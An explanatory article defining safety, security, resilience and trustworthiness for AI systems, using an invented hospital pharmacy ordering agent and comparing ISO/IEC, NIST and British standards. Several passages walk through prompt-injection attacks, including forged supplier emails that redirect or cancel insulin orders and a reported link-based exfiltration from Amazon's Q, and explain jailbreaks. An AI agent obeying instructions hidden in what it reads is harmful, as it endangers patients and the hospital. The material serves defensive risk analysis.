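# Safety, Security, Resilience and Trustworthiness in AI Systems, and What Industry Finds Hard to Implement

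## What safety, security, resilience and trustworthiness mean

Safety, security, resilience and trustworthiness are properties that buyers, engineers and regulators look for in systems that use artificial intelligence (AI). Under defined conditions, a safe system does not endanger people, property or the environment. A secure system resists deliberate attacks. A resilient system keeps providing what its users need when something goes wrong, and recovers afterwards. A trustworthy system meets its stakeholders' expectations in a way they can verify.

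A system can have one of these properties and lack another, but the properties overlap enough that standards bodies define the borders between them differently. McGarr, who leads digital work at the British standards body BSI, argued in *Safety, security and resilience in trustworthy AI*, written for the AI Standards Hub, that a trustworthy AI system has to work where safety, security and resilience standards meet. He also wrote that the AI standards then in development were only beginning to cover this area, and that established information technology standards already covered much of it. Most of the definitions in use come from general engineering and computing.

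### The pharmacy assistant

The pharmacy assistant, an invented example, is an AI agent that reads a hospital pharmacy's stock records and supplier emails and orders medicines.

The assistant is built around a trained model. In an ordinary stock program, a programmer writes the rules, such as ordering 100 boxes of paracetamol when fewer than 40 remain. A trained model gets its behaviour from examples. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes training as repeatedly adjusting the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, until the model can recognise patterns. Reading the code will therefore not show why the assistant ordered a particular medicine.

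The model here is a large language model, which learned from large amounts of text to generate, translate or summarise it. If a wholesaler emails that the 5 mg tablets are out of stock until March, the model can summarise the email or draft a reply, but on its own it can only produce text. The assistant counts as an agent because its vendor, the company that sells it to the hospital, has connected the model to other software, so that it can look up stock, open the inbox and submit an order, one step after another, with little or no human oversight. The vendor rents access to the model from another company, the model provider, instead of running it itself.

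A safety failure can happen even when nobody has attacked the system and every component is running. Suppose a wholesaler's catalogue lists morphine ampoules in two strengths under nearly identical names, and the assistant orders the stronger ones by mistake. A nurse who draws up the usual volume will now give a patient several times the intended dose.

A forged supplier email can cause a security failure. An adversary is someone who deliberately tries to make a system fail, misbehave or reveal what it should not. Suppose one emails the pharmacy in the wholesaler's name and includes a line telling the recipient to send all further orders to a new address. A pharmacist might phone to check, but the assistant treats the line as an instruction and follows it. Security specialists call this prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material a language model reads so that the model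 follows them.

Then a cooling fault shuts the model provider's data centre for six hours, and the assistant stops placing orders altogether. How much this matters depends on resilience, particularly on the fallback, which is whatever takes over when the AI component fails or someone switches it off. If a simple program keeps reordering the most urgent medicines, or a pharmacist orders them by telephone, the wards may not notice the outage. A pharmacy that dropped its manual procedure when it bought the assistant will find the outage harder to manage.

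Trustworthiness can fail without any mishap. The vendor tells the hospital that 99.9 per cent of the assistant's orders are correct. The figure may well be true, but the hospital cannot verify it, because it cannot see the test orders or repeat the test on its own records, and it does not know whether the provider has changed the model since the test.

### The ISO/IEC definitions

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly write standards for information technology. Their technical specification TS 5723, *Trustworthiness* (2022), is a short vocabulary. It takes its definitions of individual characteristics from existing ISO and IEC vocabularies, in fields ranging from software engineering to sustainable building. Some words have two definitions, each for a different domain. Much of the overlap between the terms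 exists because nobody designed them as a set.

ISO/IEC defines safety as the property of a system such that it does not, "under defined conditions", lead to a state that endangers human life, health, property or the environment. Because the definition concerns dangerous states, the safety failure has already occurred when the morphine ampoules reach the shelf, even if a pharmacist spots them in time. Someone must also define the conditions. If the vendor has defined them only for adult wards, it has not yet made any safety claim about a children's ward. The committee adapted the definition from a 2017 standard on software life cycles, changing one phrase so that safety is a property of the system rather than an "expectation" about it. Whether a system is safe therefore does not depend on what people expect.

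The same vocabulary defines security as resistance to intentional, unauthorised acts designed to cause harm or damage to a system. The mistaken order of ampoules falls outside this definition because nobody intended harm. Read literally, the definition also excludes some deliberate attacks. The forged email leaves the assistant in working order, and a thief who copies patient records damages no system. ISO/IEC fills part of this gap with a separate entry for information security, the preservation of confidentiality, integrity and availability. This means that outsiders cannot read the information, nobody can alter it without authority, and authorised people can get at it when they need it. It is more useful to read "security" as covering both entries, meaning resistance to intentional, unauthorised acts against a system, its data or its functions.

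Resilience is one of the words with two definitions. For systems, it is the capability to keep functions and structure intact through internal and external changes, and to "degrade gracefully" where that cannot be avoided. For governance, the way people direct an organisation, it is the ability to foresee an event that might cause disruption, natural or man-made, and adapt to it, to resist it, or to recover from it quickly. During the provider's outage, the hospital needs the assistant to drop to a reduced service instead of stopping, which only the systems definition mentions, and it needs normal ordering to recover soon afterwards, which only the governance definition mentions. A newer standard, ISO/IEC's *Systems resilience concepts* (2026), combines the parts, describing resilience broadly as the capabilities to avoid, withstand and recover from adversity.

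Trustworthiness can include the other three properties. ISO/IEC TS 5723 defines it as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way" and lists fifteen characteristics as examples, including safety, security, resilience, privacy, accuracy and usability. Which characteristics apply depends on the product and the setting. Verification includes measurement and demonstration by objective evidence. The computer scientist Peter Neumann uses the word in an older, plainer sense, in which something is trustworthy if it is worthy of being trusted to satisfy its expected requirements. He observed that users often trust systems that are not worthy of it. The pharmacy assistant fails the verification requirement, which Neumann's definition does not include. An assistant that met every expectation but could not be verified to do so would be trustworthy under his definition but not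 under TS 5723.

### Reliability, robustness and distribution shift

Reliability also comes up when a vendor claims that a product works. The ISO/IEC vocabulary defines a system's reliability as its ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions. The conditions include how people operate the system, the stress on it, its environment and its maintenance. (A looser definition for cybersecurity requires only consistent intended behaviour and results.) A reliability figure tells a buyer very little without a period and a set of conditions, and the vendor's 99.9 per cent has neither.

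Robustness is a system's ability to keep performing at the same level "under a variety of circumstances". The committee took this definition from a companion standard published the same month, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), but replaced "any" circumstances with "a variety of" circumstances in TS 5723. No finite set of tests can cover every circumstance, so testing alone could not show that a system met the original definition. A vendor can meet the amended definition and demonstrate it, but the definition doesn't specify how much variety is enough. A vendor can call its assistant robust after trying it in three hospitals or in three hundred, so the buyer has to ask which circumstances the vendor means.

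For a trained model, the circumstance to ask about most often is distribution shift, a difference between the training data and the data the model receives in use. A hospital opens a children's ward, a wholesaler redesigns its invoices, or a new illness changes what doctors prescribe, but the model still has the weights that suited the old data. Bengio and colleagues use the term "out-of-distribution failure" for when a system fails at its intended function because it is given inputs, environments or tasks that it did not encounter during training. Many shifts cause no such failure, and a robust system keeps working under a good range of them.

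A shift can make a reliability figure a poor guide to how a system now performs. In an invented example, the assistant places 200 orders a week and gets one in a thousand wrong, with each error independent of the others. The chance of a week without a wrong order is 0.999^200, or about 82 per cent. Then the children's ward opens, and 50 of the 200 weekly orders are for liquid medicines and small doses that hardly appeared in the training data. The assistant gets one in fifty of these wrong, so the chance of a week without a wrong order falls to 0.999^150 × 0.98^50, or about 31 per cent. The assistant has not changed, and the vendor's figure is still correct for the orders on which the vendor measured it.

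"Robustness" has a second sense in AI documents. Bengio and colleagues define it as behaving safely in a wide range of circumstances, including when malicious users try to make the system act harmfully. An assistant that stops and calls a pharmacist whenever it meets an unfamiliar medicine behaves safely on the new ward, so it is robust in this second sense. But its performance at placing orders there has fallen to zero, so it is not robust in the sense of TS 5723. Bengio and colleagues also define the safety of an AI system more broadly, as being unlikely to cause harm through either malfunction or malicious misuse. The proper scope of "AI safety" is disputed.

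### The NIST framework

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adopted much of this vocabulary in its AI Risk Management Framework, a guide for organisations that build or use AI, which it is now revising. The framework's section on definitions, *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI: it is valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; protective of privacy; and fair, which includes managing harmful bias. NIST treats "valid and reliable" as the basis for the others. Validation here means confirming with objective evidence that a system meets the requirements of its intended use. NIST also holds that a system is only as trustworthy as its weakest characteristics.

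NIST quotes the TS 5723 definitions of safety, reliability and robustness almost word for word. It also calls robustness "generalizability", and warns that a system which generalises poorly beyond its training data creates and increases risk. NIST comes closer to Bengio and colleagues when it adds that a robust system should also minimise potential harm to people in an unexpected setting. The assistant that halts on the children's ward would partly meet this requirement.

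The two vocabularies differ on resilience. NIST lists it with security as a single item and describes it in two ways. It first describes a resilient system as one that can withstand unexpected adverse events, or that maintains its functions and degrades "safely and gracefully" when it must. This follows TS 5723 but adds "safely". The next paragraph describes resilience as the ability to return to normal function after an unexpected adverse event.

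Two products can rank in opposite order under these descriptions. Imagine that one assistant keeps ordering urgent medicines by a simple rule throughout the six-hour outage, but leaves errors in the stock records that take staff two days to correct. A second assistant stops completely, then resumes with correct records within minutes of the provider's service returning. The first withstands the outage better, but the second returns to normal faster. If a hospital asks two vendors for "resilience" without specifying which meaning it intends, their answers may both be honest but not comparable.

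NIST calls security and resilience "related but distinct", but in the same passage writes that "security includes resilience" and also covers measures to avoid, protect against, respond to or recover from attacks. The two are linked, since the backup that gets a pharmacy through a flood also helps it after a break-in. Read literally, however, NIST's wording would make the provider's cooling fault a security matter, even though no adversary was involved. It would not be one under the ISO/IEC definition of security, which requires an intentional act. If a hospital treats resilience as part of security, its security team, which focuses on adversaries, may take charge of the fallback. The pharmacists, who know which medicines cannot wait six hours, may never be consulted. Keeping the terms separate, with resilience covering disruption from any cause, avoids this.

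### Five facets of trustworthy software

This vocabulary predates large language models. In June 2014 a British government minister launched PAS 754, a BSI specification for trustworthy software. *How to make software more trustworthy*, from BCS, the British professional body for computing, describes it as the outcome of almost a decade of work, largely with government sponsorship. BSI names five aspects of trustworthiness in the specification: safety, reliability, availability, resilience and security.

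The *TS Framework* from the Trustworthy Software Foundation, a British non-profit that promotes the scheme, defines each of these "facets" in one line. Safety is the ability of software to operate without harming anything or anyone. Reliable software operates correctly, and available software operates when required. Resilience is the ability to recover from errors quickly and completely, which matches NIST's return to normal but omits graceful degradation. Security is protection against malware, hackers "or accidental misuse". A pharmacist who accidentally pastes patient records into the wrong window would be a security problem under this definition but not under TS 5723, which requires the act to be intentional.

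Availability has its own entry here, separate from resilience, which helps in describing the provider's outage. The language model is unavailable for six hours, but the pharmacy may still be able to obtain its medicines during that time, and resilience concerns whether it can.

The Trustworthy Software Initiative's *Trustworthy Software Essentials* (2016), guidance from the government programme behind the specification, says that nobody can prove software completely free of defects or should expect it to be. Software should be as trustworthy as its purpose requires. The guidance sets out levels from 0, for software with no trustworthiness requirement, to 4, for specialised software with an explicit need for trustworthiness. An organisation picks a level based on how much it relies on the software and the worst effect a defect could have. Two assistants running on the same model could therefore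 belong at different levels if one orders paper towels and the other orders morphine.

BSI's *Information technology. Systems trustworthiness*, a later standard that extends the approach from software to systems, keeps the same five facets. NIST's guidance on systems security has a similar list, with privacy in place of availability. Neither list includes robustness, so a buyer who used only the five facets would have to raise distribution shift under reliability, by asking on what data the software "operates correctly".

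In the senses that fit the pharmacy assistant best, the terms divide up as follows.

| Term | What it protects | Against what |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | People, property and the environment | Dangerous states that the system brings about under defined conditions |
| Security | The system, its data and its functions | Intentional, unauthorised acts by an adversary |
| Resilience | The service that users need | Disruption from any cause, including faults, outages and attacks |
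| Reliability | Required performance over a given time | Failure under the given conditions |
| Robustness | The level of performance | Changed circumstances, including distribution shift |
| Trustworthiness | The people who rely on the system | Unmet expectations, and claims that nobody can verify |

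## How safety and security differ and how each depends on the other

People commonly distinguish safety from security by the direction of the harm (from the system to the world or from the world to the system) or by whether anyone intended it. These two tests usually give the same result, but they give different results for several kinds of incident that are important in AI, including misuse by authorized users.

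### Direction and intent

Engineers of aircraft and other critical systems distinguish safety from security by the direction of harm. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) say that safety concerns the harm a system may do to its environment, and security concerns the harm the environment may do to the system. If the pharmacy assistant harms patients by ordering morphine in the wrong strength, that is a safety failure, whereas a thief copying its purchase records is a security failure. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, make nearly the same distinction but add that the outsiders who threaten the system are malicious. A lightning strike on a data centre is therefore a security matter under a literal reading of Bloomfield and Rushby's definition, but not under Qi and colleagues' definition.

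Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, distinguish safety from security by intent. They define AI safety as avoiding unintended harmful outcomes, even when the inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use are uncertain. They define AI security as withstanding intentional attacks on the system's data, algorithms or operations.

They illustrate the difference with two ways of protecting a message. For example, a hospital sends a drug wholesaler the order "40 boxes" over a line where electrical noise may corrupt it. The hospital's computer applies a public formula, the cyclic redundancy check (CRC, a common kind of checksum), to the message m and sends the result, S = CRC(m), along with it. The wholesaler's computer applies the same formula to the message m′ that arrives. If CRC(m′) differs from S, something changed on the way, and the wholesaler asks for the order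 again.

Random noise will very rarely change a message and its checksum so that they still match, but an adversary can do it every time. She changes 40 to 400, works out the new checksum with the same public formula, and sends both. The defence against her is a message authentication code, S = MAC(m, k), which depends on a secret key k that only the hospital and the wholesaler hold. Without k, she cannot produce a code that matches "400 boxes". The checksum was a sound defence against noise, but its designers had not built it to detect deliberate tampering.

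### Where the hard cases fall

Crossing the two tests gives a grid with four cells.

| | Nobody intends the harm | Somebody intends the harm |
|---|---|---|
| The system harms the world | A biased model; morphine ordered in the wrong strength | Misuse by an authorised user; the dangerous answers of a jailbroken chatbot |
| The world harms the system | A power cut | The jailbreak itself; theft of patient records |

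Both tests put the biased model under safety. Suppose the assistant regularly orders too little of a medicine that mainly one ethnic group needs, because the hospitals in its training data had few patients from that group. Nobody intended this, and the harm runs from the system to the patients. But an adversary who tampered with the training data could cause the same shortfall, and it would then be a security failure that led to a safety failure. The orders would look identical in both cases, so the hospital may have to investigate to find out which kind of problem it has.

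A power cut harms the system without anyone intending it, so it is a security matter if security is defined by the direction of harm, but not if it is defined by intent. Calling it a safety failure is odd as long as no patient suffers. It fits better under resilience, though it becomes a safety matter if the medicines run out.

The tests also give conflicting results for a pharmacist who uses her own login to order opioids that she means to sell. She breaks no barrier, and the assistant does as she asks. The harm runs from the system to the world, which suggests safety, but she intends it, which suggests security. The ISO/IEC definition of security does not settle the matter because it depends on whether the act is "unauthorised", and the hospital has authorised her to place orders but not to steal. Lin and colleagues sort misuse by motive and class deliberate exploitation under security.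 They also count a patient's good-faith reliance on a chatbot's mistaken medical advice as misuse, but class it under safety.

A jailbroken chatbot occupies two cells because breaking its guardrails harms the system, and the answer that follows may harm the world. Guardrails are the limits a developer has trained into a model or built around it, and a jailbreak is an input that gets past them. Qi and colleagues use the distinction between these two harms to explain a dispute about whether jailbreaks matter. Critics pointed out that when researchers tricked a chatbot into explaining how to build a bomb, the instructions were naive and impractical, so nobody was in danger. From a security point of view, the attack is still a failure of the system, because the guardrail was supposed to hold whatever the answer was worth. Qi and colleagues also expected the answers to become more dangerous as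 models improved, and the critics' argument has since become weaker. In spring 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its multi-step cyber-attack simulations, which suggests that jailbreaking such a model could give an attacker practical help.

Intent is not always clear. Qi and colleagues mention people who feed a chatbot provocative inputs out of curiosity or for fun, as happened with Microsoft's Tay. Some of these people would hardly count as adversaries, but the chatbot fails in the same way.

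### Expected loss and worst-case loss

The two fields also do their sums differently. Let θ stand for everything the designers can choose, including the model's weights, and let L(θ, x) be the loss when the system meets an input x. Safety work usually tries to make the average loss small over the inputs that ordinary use will bring, which follow some distribution D:

minimise over θ: E[L(θ, x)], with x drawn from D

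Security work tries to make the largest loss small, over the set A of everything the adversary is able to do:

minimise over θ: max L(θ, a), over all a in A

Qi and colleagues call the security problem a minimax game and observe that an attacker may be able to trigger every time a failure that happens by accident once in a million times. Suppose a vendor's AI assistants place 100,000 orders a year across ten hospital pharmacies, and a rare combination of characters in a supplier's email makes an assistant drop an order. In honest emails, the combination turns up once in a million orders. The expected number of dropped orders is 100,000 × 0.000001 = 0.1 a year, or one in ten years, and the chance of at least one in a given year is about 9.5 per cent. Few hospitals would refuse the product for that. An adversary who knows the combination and can get it into an email can make an assistant drop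 an order whenever she likes. If she does this once a week, the same product fails 52 times a year, 520 times the number expected by accident.

The two calculations can favour different products. Suppose a rival assistant drops one order in 10,000, or ten a year, regardless of what the emails say. Its expected loss over honest emails is a hundred times higher than the first assistant's, but its worst-case loss is lower. A hospital could try to combine the two measures by estimating q, the chance that someone finds and exploits the rare combination in a given year. The first assistant then has 0.1 + 52q expected failures a year, which exceeds the rival's ten once q is above about 0.19.

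Nobody knows q. Accidents are fairly stable, so a large enough record of them gives usable probabilities, except for the occasional event that could not have been predicted from the record. Adversaries change their methods and look for the weakest point, which is why Qi and colleagues consider past data a poor guide to security failures. For example, the vendor may log no attacks until somebody publishes how to carry one out.

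Worst-case reasoning is also difficult, because someone must decide what goes into A. If A includes bribing the chief pharmacist, every design does badly and the calculation can't help anyone choose between them. Security engineers therefore begin with a threat model, which describes who the adversary might be and what she can do. Any claim that a system is secure holds only against the adversaries in that model.

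Developers of language models mostly treat guardrail training as a safety problem. They collect requests that testers wrote to elicit forbidden answers, and adjust the model until it rarely complies. This lowers the average loss on similar requests, but jailbreaks typically differ from the requests used in training. Adversarial training is closer to the minimax formula. For each training example, the developer searches for the most damaging alteration within set limits and trains the model on the altered version.

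Researchers also judge safety and security results by different standards. One successful attack is often enough to discredit a defence, whereas a safety measure that prevents nine accidents in ten has clearly done some good. Qi and colleagues warn against confusing these standards. They cite a 2019 study by Hendrycks and Dietterich, in which a defence that attackers had already bypassed still made image classifiers more robust to ordinary image corruption. A filter that a determined attacker can bypass may therefore be worth keeping for the accidents it prevents. Similarly, a fall in accidents does not show that a vendor's product can withstand an attack.

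### From a hidden instruction to an empty shelf

Qi and colleagues describe how a security failure can turn into a safety failure. An adversary compromises some property of the system, the system behaves abnormally, and that behaviour harms people or things around it. But many breaches hurt nobody outside the system.

For an AI agent, the chain often begins with prompt injection. The assistant's model receives the vendor's instructions, the pharmacist's request and the supplier's email as one long text. The model has been trained to act on instructions in ordinary language, and nothing in this arrangement guarantees that it will treat the email purely as information. In the usual jailbreak the user is trying to get round the rules, but in a prompt injection hidden in an email, the user may be the victim. Qi and colleagues mention a 2024 demonstration on Q, Amazon's assistant for businesses,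 in which injected text made the model produce a link that would have sent the chat history to the attacker's server if a user had clicked on it.

Now suppose that an email in a supplier's name contains a hidden instruction to cancel the hospital's open orders for insulin. The assistant reads the email and cancels the orders. At this point the only harm is to the system, which an attacker now controls. The stock records still list the insulin as on its way, so no alert goes out. The hospital has 120 insulin pens and uses 30 a day. On the fifth morning a nurse finds the shelf empty, and a patient misses a dose.

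The hospital had four days to notice the attack. A pharmacist who counted the insulin every evening, as a precaution against late deliveries, would have caught the problem without knowing that an attack had caused it. So either a safety measure or a security measure can interrupt the chain of events. But the safety measure needs protection too, as Lin and colleagues point out about emergency shutdown mechanisms. If the assistant reports the evening count, anyone who controls the assistant can falsify it.

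Attacks on computer systems that contained no AI have affected patients. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, gives examples in guidance that the consultancy Innolitics reproduces. WannaCry, a program that locked computers and demanded payment, affected hospital systems and medical devices worldwide. In 2020 a similar attack on a German hospital delayed care by forcing ambulances and staff to take patients elsewhere.

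### From a trusting assistant to a way in

The dependence also runs the other way. In a hypothetical example, pharmacists complained that an early version of the assistant asked them to confirm every change a supplier made. The vendor responded by letting it accept new delivery dates and product substitutions from any email that looked like a supplier's. In a trial with 10,000 genuine emails, three contained typing errors that led to a wrong substitution, and staff caught all three at delivery. The vendor's safety review recorded the matter as minor, which was correct as long as senders were honest.

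A safety weakness can make a system less secure. Lin and colleagues describe a system that is too trusting because its developers gave it the wrong objectives, which makes it easier to manipulate through prompt injection. For example, an attacker could deceive an AI assistant with an email that looks like a supplier's, without breaking into anything. Attackers can then extract confidential information or make the system take unauthorised actions. They can also exploit a predictable bias in a model, for instance to target disinformation.

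In the two formulas, the flaw causes a tiny average loss over D and a large maximum loss over A. A review that ranks flaws by the harm they have caused so far will put this one near the bottom. Reviewers would also have to ask who could trigger each flaw on purpose.

Fixing the flaw may not solve the problem. If the vendor restricts changes to addresses in the hospital's supplier list, adversaries will try to get an address onto the list. Lin and colleagues call this an adversarial cycle, in which a patch can introduce new safety or security weaknesses, and conclude that managing them never ends.

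### Four views of how the fields should relate

Safety and security depend so much on each other that it is not obvious they should have separate names, budgets and staff. People have argued for at least four arrangements. In the United States, a panel of the National AI Advisory Committee debated how broadly NIST's AI safety institute should define its subject.

Some hold that safety includes security. The best reason is that safety aims to prevent harm, and a patient who misses her insulin is equally ill whether the cause was a software fault or a forged email. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) defines AI safety in this wide sense, as the understanding, prevention and mitigation of harms from AI, whether "deliberate or accidental", and whether physical, psychological, social or economic. Bengio and colleagues also count malicious misuse as a safety matter.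 The wide sense covers a jailbroken chatbot, a pharmacist who steals, a biased model and a power cut that hurts someone. It fits less well when a thief copies a model's weights and does nothing further, since the AI has not yet caused any harm.

The main practical objection to treating security as part of safety is that security gets overlooked. Qi and colleagues searched Meta's 2023 report on its Llama 2 models and found 299 uses of "safety" and five of "security", none of which referred to attacks on AI. This is weak evidence, because a report could discuss attacks at length under the name of safety and produce the same count. Their stronger argument is that people use "safety" differently. A researcher who lobbies for "AI safety" rules may assume they will cover attacks, while the official who drafts them uses the narrow sense common in engineering and leaves attacks out.

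Others hold that security includes safety, a position that Qi and colleagues attribute to the security writer Joseph Thacker. This view has some mathematical support. If A contains every input that ordinary use can bring, the average loss over D can never exceed the maximum loss over A, so a system that is good enough against the worst adversary is also good enough in ordinary use. But developers cannot yet guarantee this for a language model, and real threat models rarely include every ordinary input in A. This view also leaves out the power cut, which has no adversary. Someone who looks only at the maximum loss will miss the biased model too, because a one-day delay to the same group of patients, repeated on every order, is never the worst thing that could happen on any single order.

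A third group wants to keep safety and security separate. Qi and colleagues cite Amodei and colleagues, whose 2016 paper on AI safety concentrated on accidents and treated security as a neighbouring field, and Khlaaf, who separates alignment, systems safety and security. Differences in expertise are a good argument for separation. Someone who can design a checksum may not be able to design an authentication code, and airlines employ different people to enforce maintenance standards and to screen passengers. Separation works well for the biased model and the stolen records. It works less well for the jailbroken chatbot, because the safety team can say that an attacker caused the problem and the security team can say that it isn't responsible for the content of answers. The overly trusting assistant is also neglected, because one team considers it a minor flaw and the other may never hear of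 it.

The remaining view is that organisations should keep separate definitions of safety and security but manage the risks jointly. Qi and colleagues argue for this, and Lin and colleagues reach the same conclusion, although they insist most strongly on the distinction. This approach handles the hard cases best, because a joint review covers both halves of the jailbreak and can move the trusting assistant from one list to the other. It still leaves out the power cut unless someone adds disruption without an adversary to its scope, and someone must still choose when a measure that helps one property harms the other. On the evidence of these cases, it is nevertheless the most sensible arrangement, because a competent manager can see and correct its weaknesses, whereas the omissions in the other approaches tend to be harder to notice.

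### What the choice of words has changed

The distinction between safety and security affects research funding and may affect legal liability. The US National Science Foundation's programme on safe learning systems excluded research on securing them against adversaries, which the defence agency DARPA funded under a separate programme. A researcher studying the trusting assistant would have had to choose whether to describe the safety or the security half of the project. On liability, Qi and colleagues suggest that a US company could be liable if it fitted no guardrails and its model failed and caused harm. If the company had followed best practice and a user broke through the guardrails, a court might find that the user's act broke the causal link between the company and the harm. They add that AI liability is unsettled, and that there is no agreed best practice against such attacks by which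 to judge a company.

#### Medical devices

US medical device rules show that a general duty of safety can fail to ensure security. The FDA's quality regulations already required manufacturers to manage risk. According to Qi and colleagues, the agency still had to issue guidance in 2014 to make sure that manufacturers considered cybersecurity explicitly, and Congress made this a legal requirement in 2022. The FDA also issued *Postmarket Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* in 2016 for products already on sale.

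The FDA's 2023 guidance stressed the difference between managing cybersecurity risk and managing safety risk, as the law firm King & Spalding noted. The agency also recommended that manufacturers document their method for transferring security risks into the safety risk assessment, according to Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Medical Device Manufacturer Cybersecurity Responsibilities* (2023). For example, the security team for an intravenous drug pump might identify the risk that an intruder on the hospital network changes the flow rate. The safety team, which already knows what an overdose does, would then list the intruder alongside a faulty motor as a possible cause. The team can estimate the likelihood of a motor fault from breakdown records but not the likelihood of an intrusion, so the manufacturer needs a stated method for transferring that risk.

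This approach defines safety and security separately but manages them together, and industry has been slow to adopt it. The consultancy Emergo by UL observed that manufacturers have tended to use one document for safety risk and another, informal one for security risk, and that adoption of a more formal security standard was "arguably slow" two years after the FDA recognised it. The wording of the old rules was probably not the only reason for the early neglect of security, since a 1990s pump with no network connection had fewer security risks to overlook. DLA Piper (2026) attributes the latest revision of the guidance, from February 2026, partly to the growing number of devices with wireless and network connections, which has made cybersecurity central to device safety.

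#### Nuclear cooperation

Separating safety from security has had both benefits and costs in nuclear practice. Qi and colleagues, drawing on work by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, report that negotiators handled nuclear safety, which concerns accidents, apart from nuclear security, which concerns malicious acts. This separation affected which techniques the United States could share with other countries to reduce the risks of nuclear weapons. It often found safety technology easier to share, because explaining its security methods could expose weaknesses in its own systems.

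Distinguishing safety from security took care because Chinese (*anquan*) and Russian (*bezopasnost*) each have a single word for both. Qi and colleagues fear a similar misunderstanding over AI if the United States proposes a treaty on "AI safety" that covers attacks, since its partners may expect attacks to fall under security, as they do in other fields. The separate nuclear safety and security communities developed different laws and habits of sharing information, and in 2023 the International Atomic Energy Agency suggested that they would benefit from working together more closely.

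#### The renaming of the UK institute

The British government founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 with a broad remit. The founding paper put "both AI safety and security" in scope and listed four priorities for testing: capabilities that malicious people could use, effects on society such as biased outputs, the strength of safeguards, and loss of control over advanced systems. According to LBC's *Rebranded AI Security Institute to drop focus on bias and free speech*, Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said the institute would explore everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks.

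On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said that a new team would work with the Home Office on criminal misuse and that the institute would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech". It also quoted Kyle as saying that the institute's work "won't change". The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start, though Fortune (2025) pointed out that it had also explicitly addressed societal issues. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, was among the critics in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, and the Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) warned of a "potentially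 dangerous narrowing of focus".

The institute did narrow its work, but only in some areas. In a letter to a parliamentary committee ten days after the announcement, Kyle (2025) wrote that his department was dealing with bias through other programmes, and that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from malicious people. The institute kept working on both kinds of risk. After the change it was hiring for a team to counter misuse and for others to counter loss of control, according to the AI Security Institute, and in April 2026 it published work on sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear. Neither loss of control nor sycophancy fits a definition of security that requires an adversary.

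By November 2026 the institute's most prominent warning was about loss of control. Its directors set it out in de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. Burnham read a parliamentary committee their conclusion that on the current course AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, although the institute remained "highly uncertain". According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the directors also found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be enough for much more capable systems. Burnham responded by seeking an international agreement on what the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) calls "AI safety".

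Of the hard cases in the grid, only the biased model is now treated differently. We can't conclude that the new name caused this, since ministers chose the name and the priorities together and may have wanted the priorities first. But an organisation's remit affects what people think it may do next. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, want the institute to help build up the British firms that check AI systems for others. They accept that this would go beyond its remit "as a security research body", and that politicians would have to decide to widen that remit.

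## How an AI system withstands failure and recovers

A power cut that no attacker caused and that injures no patient is mainly a resilience problem. The 2026 ISO/IEC standard *Systems resilience concepts* centers on three aims: avoiding adversity, withstanding it and recovering from it.

A 2024 ISO/IEC draft defines avoiding, withstanding and recovering from adversity in terms of capability, meaning what a system can usefully do. Avoiding adversity means reducing the system's exposure to it, withstanding it means resisting a loss of capability under stress, and recovering means replenishing capability after a loss. A hospital that orders supplies through an AI assistant could avoid some outages by choosing a model provider with two data centres, withstand others by holding two weeks' stock, and recover by ordering over the telephone until the assistant works again. Engineers at first used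 "resilience" only for recovery, then added withstanding, and most recently avoidance. Under this wider meaning, a vendor can call a product resilient because it rarely fails, even if nobody knows what to do when it does, so it is safer for buyers to ask about each aim separately.

The draft counts as adversity anything, malicious or accidental, that can degrade the required capability. This is practical because staff often don't know the cause at first. A pharmacist who finds that the assistant has cancelled the insulin orders can't tell whether a forged email or a software fault caused it. Either way, she needs to stop the assistant from sending orders, count the insulin and call the wholesaler. The cause matters more when the vendor repairs the system. Attackers can repeat an attack until someone shuts them out, and they may choose a night when nobody is on duty to order by hand.

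### From disturbance to lesson

Most incidents pass through the same steps, though some steps overlap. Suppose the first step, the disturbance, begins at eight on a Monday morning, when the model provider replaces the assistant's model with a newer version that misreads the pack sizes on some invoices. Four orders in ten now go out with the wrong quantity.

A person or a program can detect the failure. A technician may see ten boxes arrive instead of a hundred, or a simple program may compare each order with the past month's average and raise an alert if the two differ widely.

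Containment limits the damage while the cause is still unknown. The hospital withdraws the assistant's permission to submit orders, lets it keep reading the stock records, and asks the wholesalers to hold that morning's deliveries. *System Resilience*, an article by Brtis, Cureton and colleagues in an online reference work for systems engineers, gives circuit breakers and firewalls as examples from other fields. Some containment has to be in place beforehand. If the assistant can never order more than a week's supply of anything, a morning of bad orders does limited harm.

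Pharmacists then fall back on ordering by telephone, starting with the medicines the wards cannot do without and leaving dressings until Tuesday. This is an example of graceful degradation, which the ISO/IEC draft defines as the ability to move to acceptable states after damage.

The vendor repairs the assistant by restoring the earlier version of the model. This doesn't correct the stock records or the wrong boxes already on the delivery vans, so staff have to deal with those separately.

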